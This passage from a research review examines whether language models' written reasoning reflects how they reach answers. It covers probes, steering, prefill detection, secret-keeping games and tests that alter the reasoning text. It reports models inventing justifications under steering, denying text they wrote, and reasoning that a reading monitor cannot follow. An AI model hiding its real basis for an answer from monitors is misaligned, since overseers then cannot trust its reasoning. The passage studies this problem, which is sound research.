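A model can also recognise inserted words when nobody has altered its hidden states. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found questions on which a model consistently preferred one option, such as indie games over blockbusters. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's side of the conversation and asked the model whether someone else had written any of it. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the insertion in 9 to 35 per cent of cases, depending on where it was, and never attributed its own text to someone else.

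A model doesn't need to remember the original reply to do this. The question is still in the context, so the network can compute what it would probably have answered and compare that with the transcript. Wang and colleagues found that style mismatches mainly affected whether models flagged the text as foreign, while preference mismatches mainly affected whether they went back to their usual answer. In one set of transcripts, testing software had left hidden formatting tags in the messages. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue, and removing them substantially changed how often models disowned the text.

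Models can also be wrong about whether they wrote a text. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost all the programming transcripts in the study, including most of the successful ones that it had written.

### Choosing a secret without writing it down

A person can silently think of a number and answer questions about it for an hour. Asking a language model to do the same is a sharper test than injection, because the model must use information that is not in the text and that no researcher has put into its hidden states. In a 2023 paper on role play, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds used the game of 20 Questions to argue that a chat model has not settled on one object. They prefer to describe it as a superposition of characters, in which the model could still be any of several players with different objects in mind.

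Kocakir and Ugurdag played a number-guessing game with ChatGPT Voice in November 2026. The assistant had to choose a number with five different digits and score each guess by how many correct digits were in the right place and how many were in the wrong place. In all five games, it said it had picked a number, but its scores began to contradict each other between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six scores left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the researchers guessed 73685, it replied that two digits were in the right place. When asked for its number at the end, it gave a number in four of the games, and each contradicted most of its earlier scores. In the fifth game, it said it had forgotten.

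These contradictions do not show that there was no secret number, since a player who has one can also score guesses badly. Consistent answers would not have shown that there was one either, because a player can avoid contradictions by choosing a new number each turn that fits all its earlier answers and scoring the guess against that. In Kocakir and Ugurdag's simulations, guessers needed an average of 5.92 turns against both this kind of player and an honest one.

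Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, used a test that can tell the two apart. They had a model host a game of hangman for four turns, then copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked for the secret word. In each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word, either the one revealed in the first branch or another that fitted the game so far. A model passed if it confirmed the revealed word and rejected the rest. The table gives the share of 50 games that each model passed.

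| What the model could see on each turn | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The visible conversation | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| The conversation and its earlier reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| The conversation and short private notes | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

The models could play the game when the secret was somewhere in their context. Keeping the reasoning helped less on a second task, in which the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness. Pass rates ranged from 16 to 82 per cent with earlier reasoning and from 2 to 26 per cent without it. A private place to write is therefore not always enough, because the model must also use it properly and not reveal the secret.

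Hidden states could also hold information that is missing from the text left after the reasoning is dropped. Suppose a model writes "cake" in its reasoning and then tells the user "I've picked a word". The hidden states for that visible sentence can draw on the reasoning, so they may contain "cake". If the software then deletes the reasoning, the new context no longer matches the old one, so the server has to recompute those states without the reasoning, and anything they held about "cake" is lost. Services that keep reasoning between turns avoid this, provided that the model wrote the word there.

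Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model limited to the visible conversation can't both keep its secret open and answer consistently with it. Write H for the conversation so far, x for the user's new message and y for the reply. The model draws its reply from a distribution that depends only on these inputs:

y ~ π(· | H, x)

Suppose the board shows "_ a _ e", so that "cake" and "game" both fit, and the user guesses K. The right reply is yes if the secret is "cake" and no if it is "game". But H and x are the same either way, so the model is equally likely to answer yes in each case and can't be reliably right in both.

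The proof assumes that either word could be the secret behind the same conversation. This holds if the model chooses freely, because random draws affect later steps only through the tokens they produce, so a choice that produces no token is not carried forward. The assumption fails for a model whose weights lead it to "cake" whenever it reads that opening. Such a model could pass the test without writing the word down, because it would arrive at "cake" again for each question and answer accordingly. Kocakir and Ugurdag report that models tend to choose the same few secrets repeatedly, but these choices were not stable enough to help much in hangman, where models that saw only the conversation passed at most 12 per cent of games.

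## Whether the answer is settled before the reasoning is written

A model loses a freely chosen secret unless it writes the secret down, but it can work out the answer to a question again in every forward pass because the question stays in the context. On an easy question, it may therefore have an answer before it writes any reasoning. If the reasoning text cannot then change that answer, researchers call it post-hoc reasoning. They look for it by reading answers from hidden states, steering those states, and stopping the model early.

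### Reading the answer before the first step

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models had to judge whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from clues about the order of three objects, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt included four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers took the hidden state at that last colon and tried to predict the answer the model would give after reasoning.

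Their probe needs only two averages. On 500 training questions, they averaged the hidden states that preceded a final "yes" and those that preceded a final "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

A new hidden state gets a high score if it points in the same direction as w. Cox and colleagues used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well the scores separate the two answers. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

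They also tested whether the models needed their reasoning. For each model and task, they replaced the reasoning in 50 correct responses, first with three dots and then with a version that GPT-5 had edited slightly to imply the opposite answer. The table gives the range over the five models, except for the accuracy gain, which is the average.

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy gain from reasoning | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
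|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1.2 points | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 points | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 9.4 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 9.7 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe's AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 model-task pairs, but in none involving logical deduction. This roughly fits the idea that models answer easy questions immediately and work out harder ones in writing. The sport questions fit less well, because reasoning helped almost as much there as on logical deduction, but the probe's AUC was usually high.

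On questions about anachronisms, the models hardly needed their own reasoning, but they often followed wrong reasoning when the researchers supplied it. An answer can therefore be readable before the reasoning is written and still be open to change, or "held defeasibly", as Cox and colleagues describe it.

The test with dots shows that the model can answer without its reasoning, but not that it had the answer at the colon, because the model runs further forward passes after the dots and can compute the answer then. The results for logical deduction suggest that this happens, because dots changed at most a fifth of the answers even though the probe had trouble finding those answers at the colon.

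### Steering towards the other answer

To test whether the direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the hidden states while the model wrote its response. For comparison, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to w. Steering along w flipped more answers than the random vectors did for every model-task pair. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, which random vectors affected less. In the smaller models, random vectors often flipped close to half the answers, as guessing would on yes-or-no questions.

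Some of the steered models invented support for the new answer. One wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that a sentence about him was plausible. Others reasoned correctly and then contradicted themselves. One was told that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand, repeated this, and then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. Cox and colleagues take such contradictions as a sign that the steering did not change the answer by changing the reasoning text.

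Two features of the experiment weaken that conclusion. The researchers kept adding the vector while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have pushed it towards "yes" or "no" directly, as they acknowledge. Much of the steered reasoning was also poor. A language model judged a random sample of 200 steered responses with wrong answers, and classified 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow, 47 as having only the false premise, and 40 as having only the faulty conclusion. Steering that disrupts the model's reasoning in general could produce many of these errors.

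The method also failed on GPT-OSS 20B, the only model in the study trained to reason at length. The AUC before reasoning was above 0.9 only on the anachronism task, and even there steering flipped hardly more answers than random vectors did.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) had more success with reasoning models on a different kind of decision. They studied whether a model calls an outside tool, such as a search function, or replies without one. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Before the first reasoning token, a linear probe predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. About 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning, the AUC dropped, but it returned to nearly 1 by the end. The decision the probe read at the start matched the one it read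 at the end more than 80 per cent of the time.

Esakkiraja and colleagues link the drop to uncertainty that the reasoning introduces. The drop could equally come from the probe, which reads the hidden state of only one token. A token in the middle of a sentence may carry little information about the decision, even though attention can still retrieve the decision from the earlier position.

They then steered each model towards or away from a tool call. They report that 7 to 79 per cent of decisions flipped, depending on the model and benchmark. The table shows the rates at the strongest steering, each based on 100 decisions. GLM-Z1-9B has no non-reasoning mode.

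| Model and benchmark | Call removed, with reasoning | Call removed, without reasoning | Call added, with reasoning | Call added, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 18% | 62% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | – | 21% | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | – | 79% | – |

A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so disturbance alone did not cause the effect. The models often made up reasons for the new decision. When asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music. Under steering, it treated the volume control as a way to play the song and set the volume to 100. Steering added a tool call in 62 of Qwen's decisions on When2Call. Two judging models agreed on how to classify 58 of these flips, and attributed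 53 of the 58 to invented facts, default values or user intentions.

Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned than when it did not. If the vector acted only on a decision the model had already made, reasoning should have made little difference. Part of the effect probably went through the written text, with slightly biased early sentences leading to more biased later ones. But reasoning also gave the researchers more tokens to steer, which could also explain the difference, and they did not separate the two explanations.

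### Recall questions and hard science questions

A probe is more informative when researchers compare it with what the text has revealed so far. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this for two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. They used MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At many points in the reasoning, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

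- A probe pooled the hidden states of all tokens so far.
- The researchers cut the reasoning off and made the model answer at once, which they call forced answering.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer the model had settled on, or replied that the text did not yet show one.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model could already give its answer but the text does not show it. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

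They measured this by plotting each method's accuracy against position in the reasoning text, taking the slope in each twentieth of the text, and averaging the difference between the methods' slopes. Suppose the monitor's accuracy rises from 30 to 95 per cent over the whole text and the probe's from 80 to 95. If the length of the text counts as 1, the slopes are 0.65 and 0.15, and the difference is 0.5.

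| Model | Comparison | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Probe and monitor | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Forced answer and monitor | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS | Probe and monitor | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS | Forced answer and monitor | 0.334 | 0.185 |

The figure of 0.417 means the monitor's accuracy rose much faster than the probe's, because the monitor started far behind. It does not mean that 41.7 per cent of the reasoning was idle. A value near zero means the two rose at about the same rate, which could happen even if the probe stayed well ahead throughout. DeepSeek-R1's 0.012 is good evidence of gradual reasoning only because both methods began near chance. The contrast between the two sets of questions was much smaller for GPT-OSS.

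The probe was also less accurate at the start of the reasoning when smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 answered the same recall questions. A small model may have to work through the options on a question that a large model can answer from memory.

Boppana and colleagues also looked for signs that the reasoning was genuine. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to recall questions, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 per cent throughout. In these responses, the model reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation about 0.020 times per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. One question was what a print statement without brackets outputs in Python 3. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, then switched to the correct one when the model mentioned the difference between the versions. Across all responses, though, neither changes in the text nor changes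 in the probe's prediction consistently came first.

Forecasting questions fall between recall and hard science questions in how often the answer is settled before the reasoning is written. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that when the model was forced to answer immediately, it gave the same answer it most often reached after reasoning for 67 per cent of test questions and 56 per cent of a set from early 2026. Reasoning mostly made the model more consistent in choosing an answer it already favoured.

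A model's early answer can also be wrong and persist through long reasoning. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, told Qwen3-8B that a car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash the car. Driving is correct because the car has to be at the car wash, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, and letting it reason at length hardly helped.

Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Given hidden states from just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that ended with "walk" and in 5 of 6 that ended with "drive". On hidden states from unrelated prompts, it answered "walk" only 17 per cent of the time. The model may have defaulted to walking and sometimes overridden that default late. But the oracle is a version of Qwen3-8B, so it may have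 picked up the topic from the hidden states and given the answer that Qwen3-8B usually gives. Its accuracy also depended heavily on how the question was worded. Even with hidden states from the recommendation itself, it answered "walk" in 11 of 16 runs when the question named both options and in 2 of 16 when the question was open.

### When the answer settles during the reasoning

If a model does not have its answer at the start, stopping it after each sentence can show when the answer appears. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this with gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on maths, logic and science problems. They cut the reasoning text after sentence i, forced an answer, and recorded its probability pᵢ. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

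i* = the i for which pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ is greatest

In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to a set of maths problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer tended to appear in one step rather than gradually. Before the boundary, the model often assigned fairly high confidence to one or more wrong answers and then dropped them. Solutions where this happened were more than twice as long as the others.

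The boundary came after 13 to 23 per cent of the reasoning text in Gemma 4 and after 43 to 68 per cent in gpt-oss-20b. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than the difficulty of the task. But they excluded every problem that a model answered correctly without reasoning. This removed many of the easy cases in which Boppana and colleagues found early answers, so it probably also reduced the effect of difficulty.

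An early boundary may be the sentence in which the model writes down the decisive calculation. In that case the written text produced the answer and the model checks it in the rest of the text, so an early boundary doesn't mean that the model settled the answer without writing out the reasoning. Scalena and colleagues' second experiment supports this reading. They changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems, either in the text up to the boundary or only in the text after it, and then forced the model to give a new answer.

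| Numbers changed | Answer kept, changes before the boundary | Answer kept, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly mattered, but the text after it also had an effect. Changing half of the later numbers altered 28 per cent of the answers, even though the earlier text was intact. Scalena and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the later text epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effect on the answer. When the later text is unaltered, the answer stays the same, but the model still takes that text into account, so it can serve as a check even if it usually confirms the answer.

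Agents that choose moves on a grid show a similar pattern. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that the typical agent wrote about half of its reasoning after it had committed to a move. Only 37 per cent of commitments came before the text first mentioned a move as a choice, so most were not hidden from a reader. Words related to checking were 3.7 times as frequent after the commitment as before it.

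On tasks that require a chain of dependent steps, the answer settles much later. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answer from the hidden states of each reasoning token across 12 tasks. One task was to count how often a digit occurs in a list and say whether the count is odd or even. The table gives the probability the probes assigned to the right answer after each of the last digits.

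| Position in the reasoning | Qwen2.5 7B, trained on the tasks | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| After the third-last digit | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| After the second-last digit | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| After the last digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |

When only one digit was left to count, the model had already written the running count and the last digit was in the question, yet the probes still did no better than chance. But on general-knowledge questions, the probes found some information about the answer within the first few tokens. This early signal was less accurate than the answers the model gave when told not to reason. Xu and colleagues describe it as a rough impression of the answer rather than a plan for reaching it.

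A model that gives the correct answer early may not keep giving it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) examined written arithmetic by stopping models partway through the working and forcing them to answer. It counted a model as committed only from the point after which every forced answer was correct, which usually came near the end. Models could often answer correctly right away, but gave wrong answers when stopped partway through.

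### The next word and the final answer

Probes in the middle of a reasoning text have another problem. Just before a model writes "Alice", its hidden state has to contain whatever produces that word. If Alice is also the final answer, a probe that seems to detect a decision may only be detecting the next word.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated the two in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They gave Qwen3.5-4B artificial puzzles with several candidate answers and chose the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. They trained two probes of the same design on the hidden states there, one to predict the candidate about to appear and the other to predict the final answer.

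| | Next candidate named | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | .966 (chance .234) | .221 (chance .186) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .867 (chance .244) | .240 (chance .192) |

The final answer was also hard to read until the model was about to write it. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe's accuracy was 18 per cent sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion, 39 per cent four tokens before, and 86 per cent one token before. Two tokens after the answer, it had fallen back to 39 per cent.

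To check that the probe could have detected an answer, Han and colleagues added a vector for the right candidate to the hidden states. With the vector at a tenth of full strength, the probe's accuracy on the final answer rose from 22 to 32 per cent. The probe could therefore detect that kind of signal, though it might have missed an answer that the network encodes differently.

There was also no reason to expect an early answer on these puzzles, because Llama 3.1 8B scored at chance on them when it had to answer directly. The result shows that a probe can seem to detect a decision when it is only detecting the next word, but it doesn't show that this happened with other researchers' probes.

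Han and colleagues then found the opposite pattern in a thinking model. They had Qwen3-8B reason about multiple-choice questions from MMLU and used a probe that pools the whole text so far, like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. At points where the next option mentioned was not the final answer, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, compared with 23 for the probe for the next option. Even before the text had mentioned any option, the final-answer probe beat its baseline by 40 points. It predicted the answer the model would give, not the correct one. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, it predicted the model's answer 80 per cent of the time and the correct answer 12 per cent.

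The model, task, choice of positions and probe all differed between these two experiments, so the cause of the reversal is uncertain. Han and colleagues tried to test both models on both tasks, but the probes for the next mention did not train reliably on the puzzles. The next-word problem hardly affects Cox and colleagues' results, because the token after their colon was normally the start of the reasoning, not the answer.

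Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found another decision that forms late. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and had to decide whether an assistant should speak up or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a probe on the hidden states had an AUC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a predictor that used only the words of the conversation. After the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.976. Comparing a probe with a text-only predictor shows how much of the probe's success comes from clues in the input.

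The AUC of 0.976 is less informative. By the end of its reasoning, the model has often written down its decision, and the probe may be detecting that text. Mendi and Bent had trained another version of the model to decide without reasoning, and it gave an AUC of 0.997 at the end of the prompt. In that version, the end of the prompt comes immediately before the decision, which is also where Han and colleagues' probes worked best.

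### Why the findings differ

Task difficulty explains much of the disagreement. Models often reach an answer early when they would do about as well without reasoning, as on anachronisms and recall questions. They rarely do so when they would do little better than chance without reasoning, as on long counts and Han and colleagues' puzzles. Difficulty depends on the model. Qwen3-8B made no useful early decision about when to speak, and without reasoning it spoke almost every time.

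The studies also used "commitment" to mean different things. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) separates the chance that an answer would be correct if the model stopped now from the chance that its eventual answer will be correct. The same distinction applies to probes that predict the answer itself. For example, a model might answer that 221 is prime if stopped immediately, but answer that it is not prime in nine out of ten runs after reasoning. A probe trained on final answers could learn to predict "not prime" from the first token, while the model's current answer is still "prime". Forced answering measures the current answer, although the instruction to answer may itself make the model commit. Early commitment is most convincing where both methods find it, as they did on MMLU-Redux.

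Neither method shows that the early answer causes the later one. On anachronisms, a probe could read GPT-OSS 20B's answer before the model reasoned, but steering along the probe's direction had almost no effect. Han and colleagues also found little effect on the final answer when they swapped hidden states within a puzzle solution. Copying the state from just before one candidate's name to just before another's changed the next name in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for a state from a random position, but it changed the final answer in only 0.5 per cent. Li and colleagues warn that in models that reason in vectors, an answer that is readable early can still change.

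Cox and colleagues and Esakkiraja and colleagues both continued steering throughout the response, so their results can't separate an early decision from the effect of steering everything the model wrote. A better test would change the hidden state only at the last token before the reasoning. If the answer changed, researchers could replace the new reasoning with the original text and see whether the change remained.

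Even if the answer is firmly settled before the reasoning is written, earlier parts of the context could have settled it rather than the latest message. The hidden state before the reasoning depends on the whole context, which included four worked examples in Cox and colleagues' experiment and a list of tools in Esakkiraja and colleagues'. If a user remarked earlier in a chat that 221 looks prime, that remark can also shift the early answer, and a probe that detected "prime" would not show whether the number or the remark was responsible. When the answer is settled early, the reasoning text matters less than it otherwise would, and everything before it matters more. Early commitment is evidence that the latest message in particular settled the answer only if no conversation came before that message, or if the early answer stays the same when researchers put the message after different histories.

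## What happens when reasoning text is altered or removed

Suppose a model is asked whether 221 is prime and writes "221 ÷ 13 = 17" in its reasoning, and a researcher changes the 17 to 17.5. If the model has to answer immediately, it may answer that 221 is prime, but if it can continue reasoning, it may redo the division and still get the right answer. An unchanged answer could therefore mean either that the line had no effect or that the model corrected the error. Some experiments require an immediate answer and others let the model continue, so their results can seem to conflict even when they are compatible.

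### Truncation, mistakes and paraphrases

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote about four sentences of reasoning on average. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four, so 7.2 per cent of the population own at least four. When the second model changed the 24 to 20, the original model calculated 6 per cent. The options did not include 6 per cent, and the model chose 4.67 per cent.

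For each test, the researchers plotted how often the model's answer matched its original answer against how much of the reasoning came before the cut or the mistake. They then measured the area above the curve, which is 0 if the answer never changes and 1 if it always does.

| Questions | Area, truncation | Area, mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
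| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The answers depended most on the reasoning text in algebra, where reasoning also improved accuracy the most. But a model can rely on its written steps without benefiting from them. On LogiQA, the text changed many answers but barely improved accuracy, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy.

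Reliance on reasoning also depended on model size. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, it changed answers less often for larger models and, among models of the same size, for easier sums.

In a third test, a model that had not seen the question paraphrased the opening sentences of the reasoning, and the original model continued from the paraphrase. Accuracy hardly changed. This is evidence against hidden information encoded in the exact wording, although information encoded in the order or choice of steps could survive a paraphrase. The original model also wrote the rest of the reasoning, so it could have restored whatever the paraphrase removed.

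Models trained to reason at length lose much more accuracy when researchers delete their reasoning. In one study, He and colleagues replaced the finished reasoning of four open models with filler and made them answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a harder mathematics competition. The largest model solved about a third of the MATH-500 problems without its reasoning, more than any other model, but accuracy fell by a similar amount at every model size.

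They also kept only the first part of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on the AIME problems:

| Share of reasoning kept | Correct answers | Problems where the kept text already states the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

The model rarely answered correctly before its text contained the answer. He and colleagues conclude that answers enter the text progressively. This is true on average across problems, but Scalena and colleagues found sudden jumps within single solutions. The two findings are compatible because the jumps can come at different points in different problems, so the average can still rise gradually.

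Counting changed answers misses smaller effects. *LIFT* (2025) describes a finer version of the truncation test, based on the probability of the original answer a to a question q:

score of step i = log p(a | q, all steps) − log p(a | q, steps before i)

If deleting step 5 and everything after it lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. Truncation avoids adding unnatural text, but the score for step 5 also includes the effect of every later step.

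### How reasoning models recover

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, let models continue after an alteration. They chose 600 maths problems that all nine of their open reasoning models had solved. They cut each model's reasoning at one of five points and made one of seven changes. In most cases they altered only the latest step, by adding a wrong calculation or an invented mathematical fact, for example, or by replacing the step with a paragraph from Wikipedia. The same model then continued eight times.

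Most models reached the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts on nearly every problem, regardless of how the researchers changed the reasoning. The two strongest stayed above 99 per cent even after five wrong steps in a row, with a chance to reason after each one. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least well. The researchers kept only problems that every model could solve, so these rates are probably higher than they would be on problems at the limit of a model's ability.

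Models could recover from the inserted text and still be affected by it. One model, partway through a puzzle about a two-digit number, encountered an inserted paragraph about slavery and the US Constitution. It wrote that the passage was irrelevant and returned to the puzzle. Such paragraphs made the remaining reasoning 53 to 665 per cent longer, depending on the model, an effect that a test recording only the final answer would have missed.

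Models often expressed doubt straight after a change to their reasoning, with phrases such as "Wait". Sentences expressing doubt normally made up about 15 per cent of the reasoning. Their share rose after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences.

Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. When another model reworded all the reasoning so far, the share of sentences expressing doubt in the continuation fell to about 8 per cent. Seven of the nine models then wrote 22 to 62 per cent less, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. Von Recum and colleagues compared 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand to check that the meaning was the same. The paraphrasing seems to have removed the hesitations, and the models continued in the more confident style. Lanham and colleagues' model wrote only about four sentences, so its reasoning probably contained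 few hesitations to remove.

Adding "Wait" after an alteration improved results on logic problems, by as much as 20 points when the inserted text came early and was on an unrelated topic. The same word can lower accuracy when it is added just as a model is about to conclude. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) repeatedly cut reasoning off at that point, added "Wait" and made the model continue. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on the 2024 AIME fell from 54.4 to 50.1 per cent. In one case, a smaller version reached the right answer three times, then changed to a wrong one after another round.

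Von Recum and colleagues also had one model continue another's reasoning from 30 per cent of the way through, again after altering it. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was usually right on 65.3 per cent of problems when it continued its own text and on 67.1 per cent when it continued text from the much stronger QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B was usually right on 99.3 per cent when it continued its own text and on 97.1 per cent when it continued the small model's. With most of the solution still to write, the continuing model's ability mattered far more than the quality of the text it received.

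### Removing one sentence

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed single sentences from the reasoning of 16 models and counted how often the answer changed. They also gave the models each sentence alone and counted how often they still produced their original answer. The table shows some of the results for classifying film reviews as positive or negative and for solving school maths problems.

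| Model | Reviews: removal changes answer | Reviews: one sentence is enough | Maths: removal changes answer | Maths: one sentence is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the reasoning most models write is decorative, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes their answers depend on the steps. The figures for o4-mini are weak evidence for this. A review has only two possible labels, so a model that guessed would match its original answer about half the time. But o4-mini matched only 1.6 per cent of the time, which suggests that it usually gave no usable answer. The test may have counted missing answers as changed ones.

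The same problem affects Kimi-K2.5, which scored 3 per cent on the reviews when told to answer directly. Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompt formats and got 0 per cent with each. A model that could not do the task would still be right about half the time, so these scores do not support their inference that Kimi-K2.5 cannot do it without reasoning.

The low figures for GPT-5.4 and Claude are easier to believe, but they don't show that the reasoning as a whole had no effect. If two sentences both describe a film as dull, removing either one leaves the other. In a medical example from the paper, the last step names the diagnosis and the chosen option, so the model could copy the answer from there whichever earlier step was removed.

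Single sentences mattered more when the evidence conflicted. Removing a sentence changed 3 to 18 per cent of answers in three general-purpose models when invented reviews contained one clear cue, and 28 to 35 per cent when reviews mixed praise and criticism.

### Resampling from a chosen sentence

Removing a sentence from a finished text leaves all the later sentences in place, including those that the model wrote because of it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid this by letting the model write the rest again. To measure the importance of one sentence, they

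1. keep the text up to and including the sentence, let the model finish 100 times and record the answers;
2. keep only the text before the sentence and let the model finish another 100 times, so that it writes a new sentence in that place;
3. discard the runs in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one, according to a numerical measure of similarity;
4. compare the two sets of answers.

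For the comparison they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart:

importance = Σ p′(a) · log [p′(a) / p(a)]

The sum is over the possible answers a. Here p(a) is the probability of answer a with the original sentence, and p′(a) is its probability when a different sentence replaces the original.

One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which would give 20, but the first 6 becomes 110 and needs only three. Suppose a sentence proposes checking the result by converting the number to decimal, and the runs come out as follows (the counts are invented).

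| Runs | Answer 19 | Answer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence kept (100 runs) | 70 | 30 |
| New sentence, same meaning (50 runs) | 35 | 15 |
| New sentence, different meaning (50 runs) | 20 | 30 |

With a different sentence, the probability of 19 is 0.4 instead of 0.7, so the importance is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3), or about 0.19. If the researchers had kept the 50 runs in which the replacement sentence meant the same as the original, the probability of 19 would have been 0.55 and the importance only about 0.05.

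In the real solution, the model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until its thirteenth sentence, which began the conversion to decimal. The chance of a correct final answer then rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately after that sentence does not reveal the change, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

In 20 solutions by a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that reconsidered an earlier step, had the most influence on the final answer. Sentences that recalled facts or carried out calculations had less. When the model was forced to answer, however, calculations had the most influence.

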